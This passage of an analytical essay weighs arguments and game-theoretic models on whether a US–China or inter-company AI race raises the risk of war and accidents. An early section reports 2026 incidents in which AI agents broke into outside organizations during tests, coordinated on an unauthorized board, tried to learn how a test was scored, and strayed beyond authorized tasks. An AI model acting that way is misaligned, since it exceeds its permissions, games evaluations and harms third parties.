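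Mathematics has since moved much closer to his forecast. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problem set, was about 5 percent.

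Brundage also expected AI to make biological attacks much easier by the end of 2025. A randomized trial published in 2026 found that models from the middle of 2025 did not significantly help biology novices. This is evidence against his date, but it doesn't show whether models built a year later would help. Anthropic judged in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though not enough to cross the company's threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons. Brundage is worried about small groups and individuals, who mostly fall between novices and well-resourced attackers.

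His prediction that AI would transform cybersecurity has held up best. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. His main forecast is for the end of 2027, so it can't be judged yet.

### Incidents and pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was probably to learn how the test was scored.

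Anthropic had a similar problem. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three Claude models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. The incident strongly supports Brundage's claim that AI is hard to control, but it is weaker evidence that competition is to blame. Competition may have led the company to rush and misconfigure a test, but ordinary carelessness could also explain the mistake, and a company that had given up on safety wouldn't have been running many such tests.

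Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence of competitive pressure than Brundage had in 2025, when he could point only to clauses that allowed companies to weaken their commitments. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), its new policy dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change.

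The pauses later that year are harder for him to explain. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber skills and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again until it was confident that it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

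Companies can therefore show restraint even while competing for the same customers. But the pauses came after things had gone wrong, and the summer ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Pausing after a visible failure gives some protection against failures that companies can survive and learn from, but Brundage worries more about the ones they can't.

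### From companies to states

Nearly all of this evidence concerns companies, and Brundage gives no example of a military that has cut corners on AI. He concedes that slow procurement, risk aversion and a strong preference for human control may delay military use of AI. He predicts, perhaps rightly, that competition will make this delay intolerable.

A race between states may be more dangerous than one between companies in some ways and less dangerous in others. A company that sells a faulty model can lose customers or end up in court, while a military can classify its failures. A government can make its own companies follow common safety rules, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, this is much harder to arrange between sovereign states. OpenAI could pause in August because falling behind for a few weeks would cost it only money. A government that thinks second place means domination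 by an enemy would find it much harder to pause. On the other hand, governments don't launch a new product every few months, and they have more experience than AI companies of handling dangerous technology under strict rules.

The evidence applies to armies more because developers may supply their AI than because armies and developers are alike. Brundage assumes that private companies will keep leading AI development and that governments will typically get their most advanced systems from them. An army could then inherit a developer's shortcuts even if it took none itself and wasn't in a race.

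Companies can also directly cause trouble between states. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. If they had probed Chinese ones, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had made a mistake or the American government had ordered an attack. That uncertainty would have turned an accident, possibly caused by commercial haste, into a crisis.

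### The risks of a race between states

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would expose the United States to three risks: it might lose the race, it might provoke a war, and humanity might lose control of the superintelligence.

The risk of losing gives an American government a reason not to start a race it might not win. Unlike the other two risks, though, it makes the world less secure only if the winner would be worse or the loser would fight.

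Their argument that a race could lead to war relies a good deal on uncertainty. They expect a race to speed up military automation, which is Brundage's concern, but also to leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it is shifting. They note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. Each side might go to war expecting to win. Kreps could accept most of this and add that states should be more transparent with one another.

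Loss of control is the risk they consider new and possibly far worse than the others. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The figure shows that the worry isn't confined to a fringe, though it reflects opinions about machines that don't yet exist.

A race would add to the danger because the least cautious developer may decide the outcome. If nine developers judge a system too dangerous to build and a tenth disagrees, the tenth builds it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI programs in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programs are likely to have enough computing power to lead the field now. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead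 than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AGI rather than fall behind.

### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the case for racing against itself. The case assumes that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, each government has good reason to stop a rival's project by force. The United States could race without a serious risk of war only in one of the following situations:

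- Its nuclear-armed rivals don't grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- It keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, given the data centers, energy and supply chains involved.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it needn't attack. The race must then be very close, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

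Espionage makes the race more dangerous. If Chinese spies can steal American work on AGI, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about control. Slow progress would let other states keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Control would also be hardest then, because methods that worked on one system might fail on the next before anyone could replace them. A system able to defeat every rival army could also defeat its builder's. If the builder did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over the world, which could undermine the democracy they meant to defend.

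This argument is strong against someone who wants to race because they think superintelligence will bring dominance, but weaker against a government that wants better AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman say that in 2024 the prevailing view in American politics was still based on those ordinary reasons, and that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Brundage's argument covers more cases, since companies can cut corners to gain a slightly larger market share.

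A race can also be bad for everyone and still look sensible to each participant. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence.

They think the race can be avoided because both countries would prefer that neither built it. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, apparently by mistake.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth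 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, holding back would be better only if *p* were above one in two.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use payoffs, and stress that only their order matters. They begin with the view of people who favor racing, then lower the value of both sides racing because of the risks. Finally, they lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that the leader would gain a decisive advantage over a rival only slightly behind.

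| What happens | Value to a state: case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, because a state does equally well by racing or not if its rival holds back, and still does better by racing if its rival races. On these numbers alone, a government unsure of its rival should race. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. They argue that racing would convince the rival that it had to race too, while restraint backed by cooperation or deterrence would make the rival less likely to race.

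If these authors are right about what states prefer, their argument is closer to Kreps's than its conclusion suggests, because better information about the other side helps states cooperate in a Stag Hunt.

### Does a lead buy time?

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous but draws the opposite lesson, that the United States should make sure the race isn't close. A country with a healthy lead could use part of it at the critical moment, for instance by delaying for six months to check that its systems were safe. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin, and that having two years instead could easily make all the difference. He considers hopes for a treaty fanciful, because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage.

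Some in the industry have since taken up his argument. The blog post *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. Anthropic's new policy on pauses follows much the same reasoning.

The American lead, however, is small. Current estimates put the best released Chinese models two to eight months behind the American ones, much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years. A six-month delay would use up most or all of that lead. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to lose their advantage to theft unless they greatly improved their security, and Brundage's evidence on security suggests that this expectation was reasonable.

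The lead over China also belongs to the United States as a whole rather than to any one company. If OpenAI alone spent six months on safety, Anthropic or Google might overtake it long before any Chinese company did. American companies would have to slow down together to use the lead for safety, and competition between them makes that difficult.

A larger lead might solve these problems but create another. An overwhelming American lead is supposed to make a Chinese attack impossible, but Bauschard objects that it could provoke one if China saw this as its last chance to act. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would want to use its lead to work on safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

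Even so, the pauses of 2026 give Aschenbrenner some support. The companies that paused were among the leaders, and a leading company can stop for a few weeks more easily than one that is behind. His argument seems reasonable for delays that short. But the lead is too small for the longer delays he thought might be necessary, and trying to enlarge it means more of the racing he hoped to make safe.

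### Is China racing?

All of this assumes there is someone to race against. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts it. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for this story in China's public statements or its publicly visible investment. Rendall and colleagues say much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from a race.

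Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further in 2025 and argued that nobody was in a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. Countries in a race would be unlikely to allow this. The US government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is inconsistent with treating China as an opponent in a race for survival.

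Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort once Beijing "wakes up" to AGI, but never claimed that it was already doing so. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence can't rule out a later effort, because it concerns what China has done in public so far. It does shift the burden of proof to those who say that China is racing now.

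If he is right, the argument that the race could lead to war is weaker, but the argument that it could cause accidents hardly changes. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other, and the incidents of 2026 didn't require a Chinese competitor. A mistake about China's intentions would also be pushing the United States toward a race, and might then push China into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. Uncertainty would be the cause, even if most of the damage came later from the race.

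The United States could then slow down on its own without losing much. If he is wrong, a pause of two to eight months might let China catch up.

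## Does knowing more about a rival make war and accidents less likely?

Better information could in principle settle whether China is racing. In her paper "Racing Toward Clarity" (in the volume by Kreps and colleagues), Kreps expects this kind of information to keep the peace. In several mathematical models of wars and technology races, however, a state that learns the truth about its rival becomes more likely to attack it or to cut corners on safety. The effect depends on what the state learns and what it believed before.

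### When accurate news starts a war

Fearon identifies two causes of war, private information and commitment problems. Knowing more about a rival can remove only the first. For example, a state that could verify that its rival had a secret weapon would offer the rival enough to avoid a war.

But information about a rival makes war less likely only if it is credible. Kreps relies on the security dilemma, though Fearon objects that fear of another state's arms can't explain a war by itself. If a state knows that arming will provoke an attack, it's still unclear why the two sides found no deal that both preferred to fighting. If it doesn't know, it's still unclear why the two governments couldn't correct the mistake by talking. His answer is that governments gain by bluffing, so their rivals discount what they say. Published test scores would therefore reassure a rival only as far as it could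 check them.

States might also fight over a prize they can't divide, and being first to AGI looks like one. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because states can usually make side payments or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems, which he thinks may cause a war by themselves or make an information problem worse.

An invented example shows how knowing more about a rival affects a commitment problem. States A and B share a prize worth 1 every year. Each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so all the years together are worth 10. A would win a war with probability 0.7 today, but with probability 0.3 after B makes a breakthrough in AI. The winner keeps the prize for good, and fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 of the prize every year. B proposes how to divide the prize and never offers A more than B needs to.

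War today is worth 6 to A, because (0.7 − 0.1) × 10 = 6. After a breakthrough, war would be worth only 2, so B would offer only 2. If there is no breakthrough by next year, A can still get 6. Let *q* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B makes its breakthrough by next year. B can't give A more than the whole of this year's prize, so peace is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × [2*q* + 6(1 − *q*)] = 6.4 − 3.6*q*.

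This is less than 6 when *q* is above about 11 percent, and A then prefers war. Below that level B can buy peace, but the price rises quickly:

| A's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough | Share of this year's prize that A needs to stay at peace |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 15% | 114%, which B can't pay |

At 15 percent, B would rather hand over everything this year than fight. It could also promise to leave A with slightly more than 3 after a breakthrough, instead of 2, which would be enough to prevent the war if A believed it. But A knows that B would have no reason to keep this promise once it had the breakthrough.

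Now suppose A's spies correctly report that B's program is going better than A thought, and A's estimate rises from 5 to 15 percent. A attacks, starting a war that would not have happened if the spies had learned nothing. If A had started at 30 percent and learned that the true figure was 5, the news would have prevented a war.

The threshold depends on how much A would lose by fighting. If A would lose 0.5 of the prize every year, it attacks only when it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above about 44 percent. If A would lose 0.65, war today is worth 0.5 to it, less than a single year's prize, so A never attacks, whatever it learns. The threat of nuclear retaliation could easily make the losses that high.

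A government also can't arrange to receive only reassuring news. Suppose A could find out for certain whether the breakthrough was coming. Its chance of attacking would change as follows:

| Yearly cost of war to A | A's estimate beforehand | Chance of war if A learns nothing | Chance of war if A learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0% | 30% |
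| 0.65 | Any | 0% | 0% |

Clarity about a rival therefore helps when a state is already frightened enough to attack, and otherwise can only do harm. Kreps is writing about states that are this frightened, but no state has yet gone to war to stop a rival's AGI. In this model, that means every government's estimate is still below its threshold, so complete clarity today could only make war more likely.

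That conclusion is too strong for the real world, because the example leaves out the problems that better information does solve, such as bluffing about present strength. It also assumes that A's estimate stays the same when A learns nothing. If secrecy makes A more afraid each year, as Kreps expects, A could cross the threshold without learning anything new.

Uncertainty may also make war somewhat less likely. In most models of commitment problems, states know how power will shift, but in *Peaceful Uncertainty* they have to estimate the shift from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in the usual ones.

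### Programs that a rival can't see

In the example, B gets the breakthrough without choosing to pursue it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that large, rapid shifts in power mostly come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. Allowing for that choice changes the result and gives Kreps her best support.

The same numbers can show why. Suppose B can have its breakthrough by next year if it invests now, the investment is free, and war would cost B as much as it costs A. Peace without the investment is worth 4 to B. If A sees the investment, it attacks, and B gets only 2. So when A can see everything, B doesn't invest, and A therefore has no reason to attack.

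When A can't see B's investment, B can complete the breakthrough before A responds. B then keeps 0.4 of the prize this year and gets most of it in later years, for a total value of 7.6. B will therefore invest unless the chance of getting caught is above about 64 percent. Because A can work this out too, it may attack without conclusive evidence, as Debs and Monteiro conclude. It may then attack a state that hasn't invested.

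This peace depends on a credible threat of war. If A would lose the equivalent of 0.65 of the prize every year by attacking, its threat isn't credible, and B can invest openly. Transparency then lets A see that it is losing ground but doesn't stop B.

For transparency to prevent war, the rising state must also be able to hold back. Debs and Monteiro contrast military investment with economic growth, which a government can't easily stop to reassure a neighbor. Scholars have generally thought that a large, rapid shift in power caused by growth is enough to bring on a preventive war, although Monteiro adds in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that such shifts are rare. AI development involves both military investment and economic growth. A secret military program resembles the investments in Debs and Monteiro's model, and inspectors might deter it. But American companies' spending on AI is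 commercial, so a US president who wanted to reassure Beijing would have to hold back a large part of the economy. Kreps's argument for transparency is therefore much stronger for secret projects than for the commercial boom.

A government usually has partial information about a rival. Bas and Coe (2016) model a strong state that receives imperfect signals about a weaker state's arms program. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) report in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that Bas and Coe find the strong state's estimate of the time left until completion to be a better predictor of preventive war than the existence of the program.

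If AGI is similar, the most dangerous thing a government can learn is when a rival will reach it. American companies are openly trying to build AGI, and nobody has attacked them for it. A report that one of them was three months away would be far more alarming, but it would also be hard to trust, because even the company might not know how much work was left.

### A race in which the winner can cause a disaster

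These models of war assume that the technology always works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops that assumption and leaves out war. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

The model has three main quantities:

- **Capability.** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and every value is equally likely.
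- **Safety.** Each team chooses a level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.
- **Enmity.** A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity. When enmity is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

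A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. This matters a great deal if µ is 1 and much less if µ is 10, so when µ is high, skill counts for more than taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three levels of information. Suppose there are two teams, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1, and their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Lowering safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also make its AI 10 points more likely to cause a disaster if it won. Since the team has an even chance of winning, this would add about 5 points to its overall chance of causing a disaster. That cancels the gain, so both teams choose complete safety.

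With these numbers, if each team knows only its own capability, it does best by choosing a safety level equal to half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions, which gives it a score of 1.2. The stronger team can then raise its safety level only to 0.3 without falling behind, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

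Knowing a rival's capability makes an uneven race safer, although it makes a close one more dangerous. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead of 1.2, the stronger team could choose complete safety and still win, so the risk would be zero if capabilities were public. It would still be 25 percent if each team knew only its own capability.

The formulas in the paper average over all possible capabilities. They give these chances of disaster:

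| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows what µ or enmity would be for AGI. Only the comparisons matter.

The paper's best-known finding is that information raises the risk. Its safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. States can't create this ignorance by keeping secrets from one another or remove it by sharing their test scores.

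The last two columns are a better guide to what disclosure would do. Disclosure raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent for two bitter enemies when µ is 2, but lowers it from 56 to 42 percent when enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. So the finding is weaker evidence against Kreps than it first seems.

Hostility affects the risk more than information does in some of these cases. For two teams with µ at 1 and public capabilities, halving enmity lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims, but warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust this requires.

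The risk also depends on the number of teams. With five bitter rivals instead of two, it is at least 60 percent whatever the teams know. This should worry Brundage more than Kreps, because several American companies would still be racing one another even if Washington and Beijing shared everything.

### How much a small lead is worth

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this assumes too much about how research works, because a weaker team sometimes gets lucky. Their version has two states, and state 1 wins with probability

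e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a state's score, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.72), and *m* is the race's "decisiveness". If state 1's score is 0.3 higher than its rival's, it wins 57 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 86 percent when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 20.

When the model includes luck, public information is usually safer than private information. It is more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive and the states are bitter enemies. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the two are equally risky when *m* is about 6, and public information is safer at lower values.

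They explain that states which know they are almost level in a decisive race have a strong reason to cut corners, because a tiny advantage settles the outcome. If luck matters more, the same shortcut improves their chances much less, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability expect a wider gap, so they respond less to the greater role of luck. When luck decides nearly everything, no state takes any risks.

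Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 the weapon would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb another year of work would bring them. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to predict how long the remaining work would take. By then, scientists who had once published their results in journals were keeping them secret.

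AGI could follow the same course. Forecasts differ by decades, which suggests that the race isn't very decisive yet. If one approach clearly starts to work, developers will know what to do next, and a lead of a few months may be enough to win. In that case, openness would reduce accidents in the early years but increase them near the end, when the rivals are close and know it. Kreps wants states to reach AGI quickly and openly, which would make this final stage come sooner.

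Two other cases illustrate the effects of public and secret progress. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, when the United States was only about four months behind. President Eisenhower treated the American program as urgent only after everyone could see the Soviet success. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

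These cases fit the model but hardly test it. Sputnik made the United States hurry, but that doesn't show it became careless. South Africa's secrecy may have helped prevent a race, but few of its neighbors could have built a bomb anyway.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, states that don't know their own capabilities take fewer precautions, because each bears the whole burden of its own and gets only part of the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, each may choose only half the safety it would have chosen otherwise. This version seems closer to AI today. A company in third place can still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and it has less reason to be careful if the leaders aren't.

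A trailing state's behavior also depends on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and others that a wide gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Learning that a rival is far ahead may therefore make a government more cautious if its hostility is low, but more reckless if it is high.

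### What the RAND games add

The race models so far are about how careful each competitor will be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines whether two countries would race at all. In the model, one of the two is certain to build AGI, and each chooses either a normal pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, it has the better chance. If either races, both face the extra danger.

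Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 4, and that a country racing alone has a 75 percent chance of being first. The average payoffs then depend on how costly the shared danger is:

| What happens | Payoff if the danger costs 1 | Payoff if the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 7 | 7 |
| The country races alone | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Both countries race | 6 | 4 |
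| Only its rival races | 4.5 | 2.5 |

If the danger lowers a country's payoff by 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the danger lowers the payoff by 3, this becomes a coordination game like the Stag Hunt, in which a country does better by holding back if its rival does too.

Racing adds 25 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, whatever its rival does. First place is worth 6 more than second, so racing brings an average gain of 1.5. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than the loss from the danger, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

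A country that is sure its rival will race should always race too, however great the danger, because the rival has already created the danger and holding back wouldn't remove it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Investors normally wait before making a costly decision they can't reverse, but in this model the prospect of coming second leaves the players little reason to wait. They go ahead as if there were no risk, however large the potential catastrophe.

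In the RAND game, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, a country will hold back only if it has some confidence that its rival will too. The chance that the rival will hold back must be greater than the gain from racing divided by the harm from the danger. If the gain is 1.5, a country needs to be more than 50 percent sure when the harm is 3, but only more than 10 percent sure when it is 15. When the harm is 1, no amount of confidence is enough.

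Information can prevent a race if both countries already agree that racing is very dangerous. Each needs to know what the other is doing, and learning how capable the other is wouldn't reveal this.

Countries may be able to escape even the prisoner's dilemma if they choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and each country responds to a rival's racing by racing from then on. If the harm from the danger is set at 1 and payoffs before AGI arrives are ignored, a country that keeps its word gets 7. A country that cheats gets 7.5 if AGI arrives in that same round, but only 6 if it arrives later, because by then both are racing. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if there is more than a two-in-three chance that AGI will arrive before the rival can respond.

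In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a round is roughly the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Faster detection shortens each round and makes cheating less attractive, which is a good argument for monitoring. Levin and Maas described the final approach to AGI as a one-off prisoner's dilemma. That may be right if the last stretch takes weeks and inspectors report once a year, but not if it takes years and inspectors report every month.

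It also helps that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, both players cheat in the last round, because no one can punish them afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If everyone believed AGI would arrive on a particular date, cooperation could break down in the same way.

Earnings before AGI arrives can make cooperation easier or harder. If two cautious countries earn more than two racing ones, they find it easier to cooperate, especially when AGI is far off. But if racing brings better products and higher revenue, a long wait gives them more reason to race. Brundage's evidence about companies suggests that the second case is more realistic, at least until a company loses many customers because of an accident.

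The report assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and judge the danger in the same way, so its results can't show what happens when one country learns a secret about the other's capability. The assumption of shared judgment also matters, because if Washington subtracts 3 from its payoff for the danger and Beijing subtracts 1, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will have to race too once it realizes this. In that case, better evidence about the danger could help more than better information about the rival.

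Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. The countries in their model have identical payoffs, although a country that adopts AI quickly might gain from coming second. They also assume that racing makes a country more likely to be first, but a small accident could cause a public backlash that slows the country down.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is gloomier. It also starts from a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the competition worse.

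Root's result for repeated play seems to conflict with the hope that Abraham and colleagues draw from it. The cooperation they describe depends on a country being able to punish its rival later. A country that expects its rival to have a wonder weapon by then can't count on being able to do so, which may account for part of the difference. In both papers, danger to everyone can change countries' incentives. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, and the spread of AGI to more states, cooperation to stop that spread becomes possible.

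### The same news, two dangers

These models cover either war or accidents, but not both. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rival may attack a state to stop it from gaining power, but they choose to study only the hazards of developing the technology. Studying the two dangers separately hides the fact that learning more about a rival can reduce one while increasing the other.

Suppose China learns for certain that an American laboratory is two years ahead and close to AGI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this makes an accident less likely, because China can't win by skimping on safety and the Americans can be careful without losing the race. In the bargaining example, it makes war more likely, because China expects to be much weaker soon. If China learns instead that the two countries are equally close to AGI, it has less reason to attack, but both countries have more reason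 to skimp on safety.

The current gap of two to eight months looks more like the second case. If both governments knew the exact gap, they would probably worry less about sudden defeat, unless they believed that a lead of a few months could quickly become permanent. But they would also know that a few shortcuts might decide who came first.

All of these models treat a state as a single rational player. Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who act irrationally, and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm. The race models also leave out how governments and companies influence each other. A company might skip safety precautions to please investors while its government was trying to reassure a rival, and the rival wouldn't discover this by learning more about the government.

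States might do better to share information about their precautions than about their progress. In the RAND game, a country needs to know whether its rival is racing, while in the accident models, teams start to cut corners when they learn that a rival is close. An inspector could confirm that a laboratory had tested a model properly and waited for the results before going further, without reporting the scores. In practice, information about precautions is hard to separate from information about progress, because a test for dangerous abilities also measures what the model can do.

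## What do the nuclear arms races show?

Kreps's main example in the volume by Kreps and colleagues is the early nuclear age. She blames the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba on the "deep uncertainty" that both superpowers faced from 1945 to 1962. The period is a good test of her argument because the archives now show what weapons each side had and what its rival thought it had. The story begins slightly earlier, with the American fear of a German bomb.

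### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Scientists who had fled Europe, among them Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, warned the US government that Germany might use it to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* suggests that this fear was reasonable at first. Germany set up a uranium program in April 1939, months before President Roosevelt read Einstein's warning, and in 1940 German reactor experiments were comparable to American ones.

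Fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the memo on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as capable as his own colleagues. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also suited him, because he wanted the American program to speed up. According to the Nuclear Museum, unless the United States knew otherwise, it assumed that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with all of German industry behind them.

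In fact the German program was stalling. A physicist's mistake in January 1941 had led the Germans to rule out graphite for their reactors, which left them dependent on expensive heavy water. In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its scientists were still trying to produce a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi had done in Chicago in December 1942.

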